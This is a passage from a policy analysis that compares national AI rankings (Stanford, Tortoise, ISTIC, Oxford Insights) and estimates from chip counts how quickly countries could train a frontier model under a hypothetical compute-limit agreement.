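Together these seven indicators could contribute up to 15.7 points, compared with India's total of 25.54 for 2023. None of them measures the chips India would need to train a model.

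### India's chips

The government provides computing power mainly through the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of 103.72 billion rupees, or about $1.25 billion. The Hitavada's *India advances to global AIpower status* (August 2026), citing the newspaper Gulf Today, reported that the mission's shared facilities had more than 38,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the usual type of AI chip).

Private data centre companies, not the government, own most of these chips. They rent them at agreed prices to start-ups, universities and public bodies, and the mission pays part of the bill for users it approves. According to UNI, an Indian news agency, Vaishnaw put the subsidised price at a third of the global cost. The stated purpose is to keep computing power from concentrating in a few corporations, so the mission deliberately divides the chips among many users. One of the largest allotments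 so far went to Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, which in 2025 received 4,096 H100s for six months to train a large model for Indian languages.

The 38,000 chips are of several types. The government announced the first 18,693 in January 2025. About 14,400 of those were H100s or H200s, which have the same arithmetic speed, though the H200 has more memory. Many of the rest were slower. The 38,000 may also include chips that companies had promised but not yet installed.

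India's private clusters are harder to count. Some of their chips are already in the mission's total, so adding the two would count them twice. Other clusters belong to Indian conglomerates or to American cloud companies, which seldom publish chip numbers for individual countries. The estimate below therefore covers only the mission's chips and understates what the whole country could gather.

### A rough training time

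The breakout formula turns these numbers into training times. As before, the calculation assumes that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation and that preparation time is zero. The bottom row counts every chip in the mission as an H100, which is generous.

| Chips used | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 (Sarvam's allotment) | 7 days | 9.7 years |
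| 14,400 (H100s and H200s from the first round) | 2 days | 2.8 years |
| 38,000 (the whole mission) | 18 hours | 12.5 months |

The larger run would take the mission's chips about a year at best, and a real attempt would take longer. The government would have to take the chips from their current users and move them from several companies' data centres to one site, because a large run needs very fast connections between chips. If it put up a new building in four months, as fast as anyone has built a frontier data centre, the total would be about 16 months. If the developers also used as much computing power on experiments as on the final run, the total would be more than two years.

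By the rule Parshall cites, a run longer than four and a half months is not worth starting at present rates of progress, and even 12.5 months is far beyond that limit. To finish in four and a half months, India would need about 106,000 H100s, nearly three times the mission's stock. The full stock would be enough under an agreement strict enough to extend the limit to two years. The target may also be too low, since the largest runs of late 2026 have probably passed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run ten times that size would take the mission's chips more than ten years.

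The result is very different under MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a single start-up's allotment would be enough to exceed. In its six months, Sarvam could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 26 times the limit. But a country does not need a high rank to exceed it. Finland could do so with LUMI, and it was outside Stanford's top ten for both 2023 and 2024.

### The best case for the rank

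A defender of the ranking could fairly object that chips are the wrong measure for an agreement meant to last ten years. A government with money and a willing seller can buy chips within months, but a country that lacks engineers needs many years to train them. India has one of the world's largest pools of software engineers, and Vaishnaw said in Davos that Stanford ranks it second for AI talent (Storyboard18, *Davos 2026*, 2026). If talent is the slowest input to build up, a ranking that rewards it might predict breakout capacity several years ahead better than today's chip count would.

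The money seems to be available. If a chip costs $40,000 including its server and network, the 62,000 more that India would need to reach 100,000 would cost about $2.5 billion. That is twice the IndiaAI Mission's budget but a seventh of the $17.5 billion that Microsoft has pledged to spend on cloud and AI in India. Amazon has promised $35 billion by 2030, though its pledge also covers logistics (Outlook Business reports both). Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF’s ‘Second-Tier’ AI Country Remark on India* gives a projection of $150 billion of infrastructure investment by the end of 2026, including data centres and chips. With 100,000 H100s, the larger run would take 145 days.

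This argument holds only if India gets the chips before an agreement restricts their sale. India makes no advanced AI chips, and any agreement worth breaking would probably control exports. Once those controls began, engineers could not make up for missing hardware unless India smuggled chips or built its own chip industry, and building one would take many years even with a large workforce.

The government would also need control of the chips. Microsoft and Amazon will own much of the new capacity, and both are subject to American law. India could seize the buildings, but the companies could withdraw their staff and software support, and the US government would learn of the seizure immediately. Chips owned by Indian companies would be more useful for a secret attempt.

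Finally, India would need enough engineers with experience of very large training runs. Developers have trained leading models with technical staffs in the low hundreds, so several million programmers help mainly if a few hundred of them have this experience or could gain it quickly. Many Indians who have it work for American companies, and some would have to return to India.

Current policy does not give engineers in India much practice at that scale. Storyboard18 reports Vaishnaw's view that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) can do the vast majority of practical work, and that India deliberately concentrates on them. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of text). A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Teams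 that build such models learn enough to exceed a low compute limit, but they would still have to learn how to manage a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than 160 times larger.

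## The Tortoise Global AI Index

India ranks much lower in the Global AI Index, which Tortoise Media has published since December 2019. It came tenth in 2024 and, according to Taiwan News, 17th in 2025, when Stanford placed it third. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024) attributes the tenth place to India's large and diverse AI workforce. ICTT's *Информационно-аналитическая справка по отчету «Глобальный индекс ИИ 2024»*, a Russian-language briefing on the 2024 edition, adds that much of this talent moves abroad and that India still lacked high levels of private investment and computing power.

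Tortoise wants the index to measure "AI capacity", which the business magazine Raconteur describes as a nation's ability to contribute to the global AI boom and to capitalise on it. A country can capitalise on the boom using models trained elsewhere, so only part of this definition relates to how fast it could train a frontier model itself.

The first edition covered 54 countries and gave the United States 100 points and China 58.3. Zhang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that China would take the lead within five to ten years if the trend at the time continued. By 2023 the index covered 62 countries and used 111 indicators, according to Government Transformation's *UK ranks fourth in Global AI index*. The fifth edition, in September 2024, covered 83 countries and used 122 indicators. Tortoise took over *The Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, in April 2025, and the 2025 edition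 appeared under the newspaper's name. That edition, the sixth according to Comland's *Global AI Index 2025*, covered 93 countries but used fewer indicators, 108.

With so many changes, scores from different editions are hard to compare. Singapore came third in both 2023 and 2024, yet ICTT's figures show its score falling from 49.7 to 32. Russia's infrastructure score fell from 64.1 to 20 over the same year. Russia is unlikely to have lost two-thirds of its infrastructure in a year, so a change of method is the likelier explanation. Security Informed, a trade site that carried Tortoise's press release, mentions "new indicators and improved data".

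Second-hand reports of the results may also present ranks as scores. African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index* gives Tunisia 78 out of 100 for infrastructure, 88 for government strategy and at least 44 on every other component, but an overall score of 7. A weighted average of these component figures could not be below 44, so they are almost certainly ranks among the 93 countries, which would put Tunisia 78th for infrastructure.

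### Seven sub-pillars

The index has three pillars and seven sub-pillars. Implementation covers talent, infrastructure and operating environment; innovation covers research and development; and investment covers commercial activity and government strategy. The table takes the 2024 contents from *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) and the 2023 weights from *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024).

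| Sub-pillar | Main contents (2024) | Weight (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Publications, universities, building of large models | 26% |
| Commercial | AI companies, private investment, acquisitions | 24% |
| Talent | AI professionals, activity on coding platforms | 15% |
| Development | Open-source large models, patents | 14% |
| Infrastructure | Supercomputers, chip manufacturing, high-end GPUs, electricity, internet | 11% |
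| Operating environment | AI legislation, public trust, labour mobility | 6% |
| Government strategy | Spending commitments, national strategies | 4% |

Research and commercial activity make up half of the total. A country that got the top score on everything except infrastructure, and zero on infrastructure, would get 89 points. According to Campello and colleagues, Tortoise gives less weight to indicators with incomplete data, so the low weight for infrastructure may partly reflect how hard it is to measure, as with Stanford's ranking.

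Neither Puerta Pereira nor ICTT gives the 2024 weights, but ICTT reproduces the seven sub-pillar scores of nine leading countries, which allow a rough check. With the United States' total set to 100, the 2023 weights produce the published totals for six of the nine countries and totals one or two points too low for Singapore, South Korea and Israel. Moving five percentage points of weight from research to infrastructure produces the right total for all nine. Other changes might fit equally well, but infrastructure probably counted for somewhat more in 2024 than in 2023.

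The infrastructure sub-pillar comes closer to measuring breakout capacity than anything in Stanford's tool, because it includes what Puerta Pereira describes as "access to and usage of high-end GPU chips for large-scale AI training". But a company in Singapore or London that rents chips in an American data centre also has access to them, and would probably lose it on the day its government broke an agreement. The sub-pillar also covers electricity, but only as part of a country's general "access infrastructure", along with the internet. A reliable supply to homes and offices does not show whether the grid has 160 megawatts to spare for 100,000 H100s.

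A state that makes advanced chips could keep adding to its stock after other countries stopped selling to it, at least until it ran out of imported machines and materials. Taiwan, which Stanford leaves out, is the clearest case. Taiwan News reports that Taiwan came seventh for infrastructure in 2025 but 16th overall, because it ranked 27th for development, 30th for commercial activity and 33rd for talent. Chiou Chyou-huey, the head of Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration, called these three weaknesses the bottlenecks that keep it out of the top ten. The shortage of specialists would also slow a breakout attempt, but a shortage of start-ups would hardly matter if the government ran the project itself.

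Saudi Arabia's high score for government strategy made up for weaker infrastructure. It ranked first for strategy in 2024 and 14th overall, six places above the United Arab Emirates, although EnterpriseAM reports that the Emirates did better on infrastructure. Saudi Arabia had ranked 31st overall a year earlier, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024). ICTT notes that its government's spending commitments far exceeded those of the United States and China. Saudi Arabia could buy many chips with that money until an agreement closed the chip market.

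Puerta Pereira lists two limitations of the index: users cannot adjust the weights, and many of its indicators are not specific to AI. The infrastructure score is therefore a better guide to breakout than the total, and the GPU and supercomputer figures behind that score are better still.

### Scale and intensity

Tortoise also publishes separate scores for scale (total AI capacity) and intensity (capacity relative to population or economy), and the overall score combines the two. These are the 2024 figures for the nine countries in ICTT's table:

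| Country | Overall | Infrastructure | Scale | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| China | 54 | 66 | 57 | 33 |
| Singapore | 32 | 50 | 16 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 27 | 24 | 49 |
| France | 28 | 31 | 23 | 47 |
| South Korea | 27 | 42 | 22 | 46 |
| Germany | 27 | 32 | 23 | 39 |
| Canada | 26 | 27 | 20 | 49 |
| Israel | 26 | 25 | 14 | 74 |

ICTT does not give the weights for scale and intensity, but weighting scale at 82% and intensity at 18%, again with the United States set to 100, comes within one and a half points of every overall score in the table. The actual formula may be more complicated, since Tortoise could apply the distinction to each indicator separately.

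On that estimate, about 19 of Singapore's points come from intensity and 14 from scale. By scale alone it would rank eighth of the nine, ahead of Israel. Its third place is therefore mostly due to high activity relative to its small size. ICTT cites the number of AI scientists per million inhabitants as one of Singapore's strengths, but adds that the country had also made large gains in absolute terms.

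Intensity is close to useless for estimating breakout, because training time depends on the number of chips and not on population. With 100,000 H100s, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 145 days in any country. That many chips is one for every 3,400 people in the United States, one for every 60 in Singapore, and one for every seven in Luxembourg.

Suppose a country of 6 million people has 30,000 H100s, and a country of 340 million has 1 million. The small country ranks higher on intensity, with 5,000 chips per million inhabitants compared with about 2,900 in the large one. But the small country would need 16 months for the training run, while the large country would need two weeks.

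China is the clearest example in the table of the risk of using intensity to decide which states to watch. It has the second-highest scale of the nine countries but the lowest intensity, so a ranking by intensity would put it last, behind Israel and Canada. Industrial robots show the same pattern. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) reports that China has 166 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, against 1,220 in South Korea, but around two million in all.

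Stanford's tool can also divide its indicators by population. Fattorini and colleagues report that smaller nations such as Singapore then emerge as leaders. Without this adjustment, Singapore ranked tenth in 2023, with about a quarter of the United States' score.

Intensity is still reasonable to measure. An investor or a minister of education may want to know how thoroughly a country has taken up AI, and a ranking by scale alone would mostly list large, rich economies. Middle East AI News concluded from the 2024 edition that "size is not everything", which is fair for start-ups or public services. A high density of specialists might also help a small state organise a training run quickly, provided it has enough of them in total.

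The scale score is the better of the two for judging breakout, but it combines absolute figures from across the index, including publications and start-up investment as well as computing. Singapore's infrastructure score of 50 probably does not mean that it has half as much computing power as the United States, because the sub-pillars seem to include intensity, given that their weighted sum already produces the overall score.

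### What happens when the weights change

Campello and colleagues tested how far the 2023 ranking depends on Tortoise's choices. They kept the seven sub-pillar scores of all 62 countries and changed only the method of combining them. Moving one percentage point of weight from operating environment to infrastructure was enough to make Canada, ranked fifth, and South Korea, ranked sixth, change places.

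If two sub-pillars tend to rise and fall together, a weighted sum partly counts the same strength twice. Across the 62 countries, research had a correlation of 0.86 with commercial activity and 0.85 with development (1 would mean a perfect match). Research also overlapped heavily with talent, yet it had the largest weight in the index.

To correct for this, they used the Choquet integral, a way of combining scores that can take account of interactions between them. For each overlapping pair, it moves some weight from the two separate scores to the higher of the two. Since every pair in the data overlapped to some extent, their formula comes down to this:

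adjusted score = weighted sum + ½ × sum over all pairs of (overlap × difference between the two scores)

Campello and colleagues derived the overlap term from the correlations in two ways. Their stronger correction set it at 0.19 for research and commercial activity. At that value, a country with 80 points for research and 20 for commercial activity gains 5.8 points from the pair, while a country with 50 for each gains nothing. With Tortoise's weights unchanged, the stronger correction moved South Korea from sixth to fourth and brought India into the top ten. The milder correction only swapped Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany.

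This adjustment may be sensible for a general index, but it takes the score further from breakout capacity. It rewards lopsided countries, on the theory that one strength can substitute for another that usually accompanies it. But a training run needs both chips and skilled people. The Choquet integral can also represent that requirement, by giving weight to the lower of two scores, but someone would have to decide which inputs are needed together. Correlations can't settle this, because chips and engineers may be found in the same countries and still be no substitute for one another.

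Campello and colleagues varied the weights using a simulation method called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. It draws a random set of weights, ranks the countries, and repeats this many times, which gives each country a probability of finishing in each position. They then built a consensus ranking that places one country above another if it ranked higher in more than half of the draws. One version used completely random weights, and another used random weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance, with research always first and government strategy always last.

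The table gives the consensus ranks without the correction for overlap.

| Country | Tortoise 2023 | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
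| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The United States stays first and China second in every version, including those that correct for overlap. Singapore loses third place only once, to South Korea. Below them, the order depends a good deal on the weights, and South Korea ranks anywhere from third to ninth. Across all 62 countries, roughly three in ten pairs of countries are ordered differently in Tortoise's ranking than in the consensus ranking from completely random weights.

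Campello and colleagues recommend their consensus rankings as more robust than Tortoise's because the consensus rankings are closer to the simulated ones. That is not very surprising, since they built the consensus from those same simulations. Their more useful finding is that a gap of one or two places outside the top three means very little, even to someone who accepts every indicator in the index.

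The study's random weights cover a limited range of possible indexes. Each of the seven sub-pillars gets an average weight of one seventh, or 14%, which is only three percentage points more than infrastructure's weight in 2023. Infrastructure outweighs the other six combined in one draw in 5,040. An index designed to measure breakout would probably need to give infrastructure that much weight, or multiply its inputs instead of adding them, and the simulations provide almost no evidence of how countries would rank in such an index.

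A general ranking could still be a fair guide to chip stocks if countries that do well on research and investment also had the most hardware. In the study's 2023 data, infrastructure had a correlation of 0.62 with research, 0.52 with commercial activity and only 0.36 with talent. The research score therefore accounts for about 38% of the variation in infrastructure scores and the talent score for about 13%, which makes both weak substitutes for the infrastructure score. The 2023 infrastructure score was itself a doubtful measure of chips, since it ranked Russia 19th in the world with 64.1 points. The link with actual chip stocks could be stronger or weaker than these correlations suggest.

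Reweighting the index cannot show whether Tortoise counts the right things. Campello and colleagues say they assume that the choice of data and the other steps were appropriate. Erkkila (2023) found that global AI indicators present AI as a revolution but frame it in the familiar terms of competitiveness, openness and competition for talent. An index built on those terms will favour countries that attract companies and researchers. Those countries may also be able to train a frontier model quickly, but that has to be checked against their hardware.

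### The United Kingdom's third and fourth places

The United Kingdom held third place from the first edition until 2023, when Singapore pushed it down to fourth, where it stayed in 2024 and 2025. Government Transformation reported that in the 2023 edition the country had plenty of AI talent, research and commercial activity but lacked the necessary systems and infrastructure. According to ICTT's summary of the 2024 edition, the United Kingdom was struggling to hold fourth place while France, by then fifth, had overtaken it in open-source models, government spending and computing power.

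The 2024 sub-pillar scores show where the British points came from. The United Kingdom scored 90 for operating environment, second to the United States among the nine countries, and 32 for talent, behind the United States and Germany. It was fourth for research and fifth for commercial activity. It tied with Canada for seventh in infrastructure, with 27 points, and came last in development, with 12.

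South Korea scores three points lower overall than the United Kingdom, despite leading in infrastructure and development. With the 2023 weights, its better infrastructure gains it 1.7 points on the United Kingdom, but the British lead in operating environment, which covers things like AI legislation and public trust, offsets 1.6 of them. South Korea gains another 3.5 points from development, but the United Kingdom more than makes up for that with research, commercial activity and talent.

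If infrastructure's weight rises and the other six shrink in proportion, South Korea passes the United Kingdom once infrastructure makes up 29% of the total. France passes the United Kingdom at 42% and Germany does at 45%, which leaves the United Kingdom seventh. The United Kingdom also fell to seventh in the simulations with completely random weights, where research and commercial activity together carry 29% on average instead of 50%.

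The British strengths would help in a breakout. Experienced researchers are hard to replace, and the United Kingdom has more of them than most countries. But many work for Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company and trains its models on that company's chips. A British government that broke an agreement would have to persuade or compel these researchers to work for it, and would need a large computing cluster on its own territory.

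The fourth-ranked country's infrastructure score of 27 does not show how large a cluster it could assemble. A country could get the same score with many GPUs and a modest part in chip manufacturing, or with excellent broadband and few GPUs. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take four years on 10,000 H100s and less than ten months on 50,000, and a country with either cluster could rank fourth.

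## China's Global AI Innovation Index

The Global AI Innovation Index is China's counterpart to the country rankings by Stanford in the United States and Tortoise in Britain. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), which is under the science ministry, compiles it with Peking University. ISTIC released the latest edition in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Liu (2026) reports that the United States scored 78.44 points and China 60.49. The third country scored about 40, which was 20.5 points below China.

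China's score is therefore 77% of the American score. In Stanford's November 2025 release it is 47%, with 36.95 points for China and 78.60 for the United States. Someone who used these scores to estimate breakout capacity would conclude from ISTIC's index that China is a fairly close second, and from Stanford's that it has less than half the capacity of the United States.

### What ISTIC counts

The index scores 46 countries on 41 third-level indicators. These form 15 second-level groups and five dimensions: basic support, resources and environment, research and development, industry and applications, and international cooperation. China came second in all five dimensions in 2026 and was in the top two on 23 of the 41 indicators.

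Liu names only some of the indicators, including data centre provision, AI patents per person, influential machine-learning models, activity in open-source projects and venture capital. Gao (2025) reports in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* that, in the previous edition, the United States and China together had more than half of the AI chip companies, top researchers, leading papers and large models across the surveyed countries. The number of chip companies is a poor proxy for the number of chips, since a start-up with one design counts as much as Nvidia.

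The hardware figures in earlier editions had similar problems. According to Dahe.cn (2021), the 2020 edition ranked China first for supercomputers, with 226 of the TOP500, twice as many as the United States. China still ranked only fourth for infrastructure overall. China Daily's *China close behind US in Global AI Innovation Index* (2022) gives 188 machines by June 2021, so the count had begun to fall.

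Like Tortoise, ISTIC mixes measures of scale and intensity. Dahe.cn reports that China had 290 AI workers per million workers in the 2020 edition, compared with 7,133 in Singapore. Intensity indicators like this one lower China's score, and patents per person probably still do.

### Where the 30 points come from

The data year explains a small part of the difference. Stanford's latest scores are for 2024 and ISTIC's are for 2025. For 2024, ISTIC gave the United States 77.97 and China 58.01, which is 74% of the U.S. score. Using 2024 scores for both indexes reduces the disagreement from 30 percentage points to 27.

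The table compares China with the United Kingdom to check whether ISTIC's method favours only China. ISTIC's British scores come from Liu (2024), *China Is No. 2 for Global AI Innovation for Fourth Straight Year*, published by the news service Yicai, and from The Standard's *The US China AI gap narrows a new study shows*.

| Score as a share of the American score | ISTIC | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
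| China, 2023 | 70.5% | 57.3% |
| United Kingdom, 2023 | 50.7% | 38.8% |
| China, 2024 | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 46.9% | 21.2% |

For 2024, China's share is 27 points higher in ISTIC's index than in Stanford's, and Britain's is 26 points higher. For 2023, the differences are 13 points for China and 12 for Britain. Since China gains hardly more than Britain, ISTIC's method seems to put other countries in general closer to the United States rather than simply favour China. However, Britain is only one comparison country, and the two could have gained for different reasons, Britain perhaps from the per-person indicators.

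Normalisation alone could produce such an effect. Suppose the leading country has 1,000 units of something, the second has 300 and the lowest has 1. Stanford's min-max formula gives the second country 30 points out of 100. Taking logarithms first, which is common when values vary enormously, gives it 83. Liu does not give ISTIC's formula, so the index may or may not use logarithms.

The choice of indicators must matter too. ISTIC has a dimension for international cooperation, and Stanford has no equivalent pillar. Stanford also uses several indicators that suit China badly. Under its 2024 method, the LinkedIn figures and the counts of degree programmes taught in English carried about 16% of the weight. If better data had raised China's score on each of these by 50 points out of 100, its total for 2023 would have risen by eight points. That would have taken it from 57% of the American score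 to 69%, close to ISTIC's figure. A 50-point rise is a generous assumption, because the LinkedIn indicators are rates, and a country of 1.4 billion people might score low on them even with perfect data.

Dividing the remaining 27 points among these causes would require ISTIC's weights, its full list of indicators and its treatment of missing values, none of which Liu gives. It would also require the weights in Stanford's 2025 release, which may matter a good deal, since China's score as a share of the American score fell by ten points between Stanford's two releases.

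### Is the gap closing?

ISTIC reports that the American lead over China shrank from 22.02 points in 2023 to 19.96 in 2024 and 17.95 in 2025. Stanford's two releases put the lead at 29.89 points for 2023 and 41.65 for 2024, but these two figures, like India's scores, are not comparable because the releases use different indicators.

For example, an index might give equal weight to papers and investment. If China scored 80 on papers and 20 on investment, and the United States scored 100 on both, China would total 50 and trail by 50 points. If the next release dropped papers, China's total would fall to 20 and the gap would grow to 80, although neither country had changed.

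Fattorini and colleagues advise caution even when comparing years within one release, because some indicators lack data for certain years and a change in the index may reflect a change in coverage.

The same caution applies to ISTIC's series. Yicai Global reported the scores for 2021, when the gap was less than half as wide as in 2023.

| Year scored by ISTIC | United States | China | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
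| 2021 | 59.42 | 50.14 | 9.28 |
| 2023 | 74.7 | 52.7 | 22.02 |
| 2024 | 77.97 | 58.01 | 19.96 |
| 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 |

ISTIC described the gap as narrowing in 2021 as well, yet it is now almost twice as wide as it was then. American companies pulled ahead in large language models after 2021, but ISTIC also expanded the index from four dimensions to five, which probably explains at least part of the jump. It may have kept making smaller changes, since Yuz.uz gives 39 indicators, two fewer than in 2026, for an earlier edition that already had five dimensions. The gaps ISTIC now quotes for 2023 and 2024 also match the scores it first published for those years, which suggests it compares new scores with old ones without recalculating the earlier years.

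The recent narrowing may still be real. Liu lists four indicators on which the gap shrank by more than ten points each in the latest year: data centre provision, patents per person, influential models and open-source activity. If all 41 indicators had equal weight, these four would account for at least one point of the two-point narrowing. The gap in models also shrank in an American count by Stanford HAI, from 61 notable US models and 15 Chinese ones in 2023 to 50 and 30 in 2025. Of Liu's four indicators, however, only data centre provision concerns hardware.

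### ISTIC on China's computing power

For judging breakout, the most useful part of the results is a qualification from Li Xiuquan, who directs a research centre at ISTIC. Li said that China still has weaknesses in high-performance computing, that it still has less AI computing power than the United States, and that the gap in venture capital has widened. According to Liu's account of the 2026 edition, the United States is also far ahead in the size and growth rate of its AI clusters. China's second place in all five dimensions is therefore compatible with having far fewer chips than the United States.

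ISTIC also reports an efficiency advantage that might offset part of this deficit. It divides a model's score on an "intelligence index" by the computing power used to train it, and finds that representative Chinese models do 30.4% better on average than leading American ones. If a Chinese developer could match a given model with 30.4% more efficient training, a 145-day run would take 111 days. But the measure favours small models. A model that scores 50 after 10²⁵ FLOP is rated eight times as efficient as one that scores 60 after 10²⁶, even though it is weaker and might need most of that extra computing power to catch up. A country short of chips will therefore tend to look efficient on this measure simply because it trains its models with less computing power.

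Electricity is a more convincing advantage. Xinhua's *Chinese report unveils new global AI development trends* (2026) reports that ISTIC regards energy supply as a new variable in AI development. Liu adds that Chinese data centres amount to about 0.72% of the country's generating capacity, a lower share than in the United States, and that the grid has room for more. China has over 3,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, so supplying the 160 megawatts that 100,000 H100s need would hardly delay an attempt to train a frontier model if China had the chips.

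### The publisher's national interest

ISTIC belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in showing that its AI policy works. Zhao Zhiyun, then secretary of ISTIC's party committee, said in 2024 that the index was meant to reflect global trends objectively and to clarify China's current position. Stanford is a private university, but it has close ties to the American AI industry. The AI Index's steering committee includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer (Stanford HAI lists the members).

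These interests could push a score up or down. An American who wants more research funding or tighter export controls may prefer that China look close behind. A Chinese institute may want to celebrate progress, but it can also use a remaining gap to argue for a larger budget. So Li's remarks about computing power are fairly credible, though not completely disinterested.

Other indices give some idea of how China's share varies with the publisher's country. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, gave the United States 44.6 points and China 32 using 2020 data, according to the South China Morning Post's *US leads world on artificial intelligence but China is catching up*. Fudan University in Shanghai gave the United States 77.5 and China 71.4 in an AI governance index published in 2026.

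| Index | Publisher's country | China's score as a share of the American score |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2024 data | United States | 47% |
| Tortoise, 2024 edition | United Kingdom | 54% |
| ITIF, 2020 data | United States | 72% |
| ISTIC, 2025 data | China | 77% |
| Fudan, 2026 edition | China | 92% |

The subject of an index and its method seem to matter at least as much as the publisher's nationality. The two Chinese publishers give China the highest shares, as one would expect if each country favoured itself. But Fudan's index measures something different from the others, giving credit for open-weight models, multilingual models and help with digital infrastructure in poorer countries. It describes Stanford's tool as more focused on technical capability and hard power. The 72% from ITIF, a Washington think tank, is closer to ISTIC's figure than to Stanford's.

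Chinese publishers may also have better data about China. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) argues that China discloses much less about its industrial and technological capabilities than it used to, and Stanford's team warned that its figures may not capture the full scale of Chinese AI (Outlook Business). A state institute might well know of computing centres that foreigners miss. But outsiders would have to trust its figures, whereas anyone who suspects Stanford of bias can look up the raw data and change the weights.

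### What a negotiator might conclude

Suppose a negotiator knows that the United States could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 145 days, and assumes that a country with half the score needs twice the time. The negotiator would then estimate that China needs 308 days using Stanford's scores, or 188 using ISTIC's. If inspectors need eight months to detect a violation and get it stopped, the treaty looks safe only with Stanford's index.

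Neither calculation is valid, partly because the scores have no natural zero. If the United States has 100 units of computing power, China 20 and the lowest country 10, min-max normalisation gives China a score of 11 on a scale of 0 to 100. If a country with no computing power is added to the index, China's score rises to 20, although its computing power hasn't changed. The ratio of two countries' scores therefore depends partly on which other countries are in the index.

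The other reason is that the ratio of breakout times isn't fixed, even for two known stocks of chips. By direct counts, the United States has several times as much AI computing power as China. The example below assumes that one country has 2.5 million H100-equivalents and the other has 500,000, that each can use all of them for one training run, and that both need four months to prepare.

| Training compute | 2.5 million chips | 500,000 chips | Ratio of times |
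|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 120 days | 120 days | 1.0 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 126 days | 149 days | 1.2 |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 236 days | 699 days | 3.0 |

At MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, both countries would spend almost all their time on preparation, so the fivefold difference in chips does not matter. At 10²⁸ FLOP, the country with fewer chips would need more than a year longer. A negotiator who relied on Stanford's 47% when setting a low limit could badly overestimate how much longer China would need than the United States. Relying on ISTIC's 77% when setting a high limit could lead to an equally bad underestimate.

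## Indices of readiness to use AI

The indices from Stanford, Tortoise and ISTIC give much of their weight to indicators of AI production, such as research, companies and models. Other indices measure how well a country could use AI or govern it. Puerta Pereira classes Stanford's tool as a "supply" index and Tortoise's as both supply and demand. The British consultancy Oxford Insights and the IMF each publish a widely quoted "demand" index.

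Using AI takes far fewer resources than building it. To use a model that an American company trained in Texas, a hospital in Estonia needs an internet connection, a contract and staff who know how to work with the model. Training that model may have taken tens of thousands of chips in one place. A country can therefore be among the best in the world at adopting AI and still have almost no breakout capacity.

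People often quote readiness ranks as if they measured power. When Ukraine climbed 14 places to 40th in Oxford Insights' index, the WINWIN AI Center of Excellence, a government body, described the rise in *+14 spots in a year* (2025) as part of a move "toward global tech leadership". Some governments make a high rank an official goal. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, cites a Saudi strategy that aims to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, and argues that governments "invest for the index" by publishing strategies or founding showcase institutions. Such measures can raise a country's rank without helping it train a model any faster.

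The publishers encourage this reading too. In their report on Oxford Insights' 2025 index, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) discuss the results in terms of global AI leadership and warn that China's rank probably understates its capabilities.

### Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index

The 2025 edition, which Oxford Insights still listed as its latest in late October 2026, assesses how far a government can use AI to benefit the public, whereas earlier editions assessed only how ready a government was to use AI in public services. It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars.

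| Pillar | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | Computing capacity, technical infrastructure, data | 25% |
| Development and diffusion | AI companies, skilled people, spread of AI through the economy | 25% |
| Governance | Principles and rules for AI | 15% |
| Public sector adoption | Digital policy, online government services | 15% |
| Policy capacity | National AI policy, resources, international cooperation | 10% |
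| Resilience | Handling of social, economic and security risks | 10% |

The weights are inferred from the published scores. They reproduce the totals of ten countries, from the United States to Peru, to within 0.01 points.

Infrastructure thus counts for more here than in Stanford's 2024 method (17%) or Tortoise's 2023 method (11%). Iida and colleagues list adequate computing capacity first in defining the pillar, but it also covers networks and data. According to Puerta Pereira, the infrastructure indicators in the 2024 edition were telecommunications, supercomputers, broadband quality, 5G networks and the adoption of technologies such as AI and virtual reality. UCLA's *Data Critique* lists the TOP500 among the sources, so the supercomputer indicator presumably had the same gaps as Stanford's. Because the 2024 edition weighted everything equally at each level, supercomputers made up 2.2%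 of the total, compared with 5.6% for the gender gap in internet access and 8.3% for having a national AI strategy.

The 2025 scores suggest that hardware for training large models still counts for little in the AI infrastructure pillar. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, scores 41.71, more than half of China's 78.36. South Africa and Viet Nam both score higher than Taiwan.

| Country | Overall rank | AI infrastructure | Public sector adoption |
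|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 91.77 | 92.87 |
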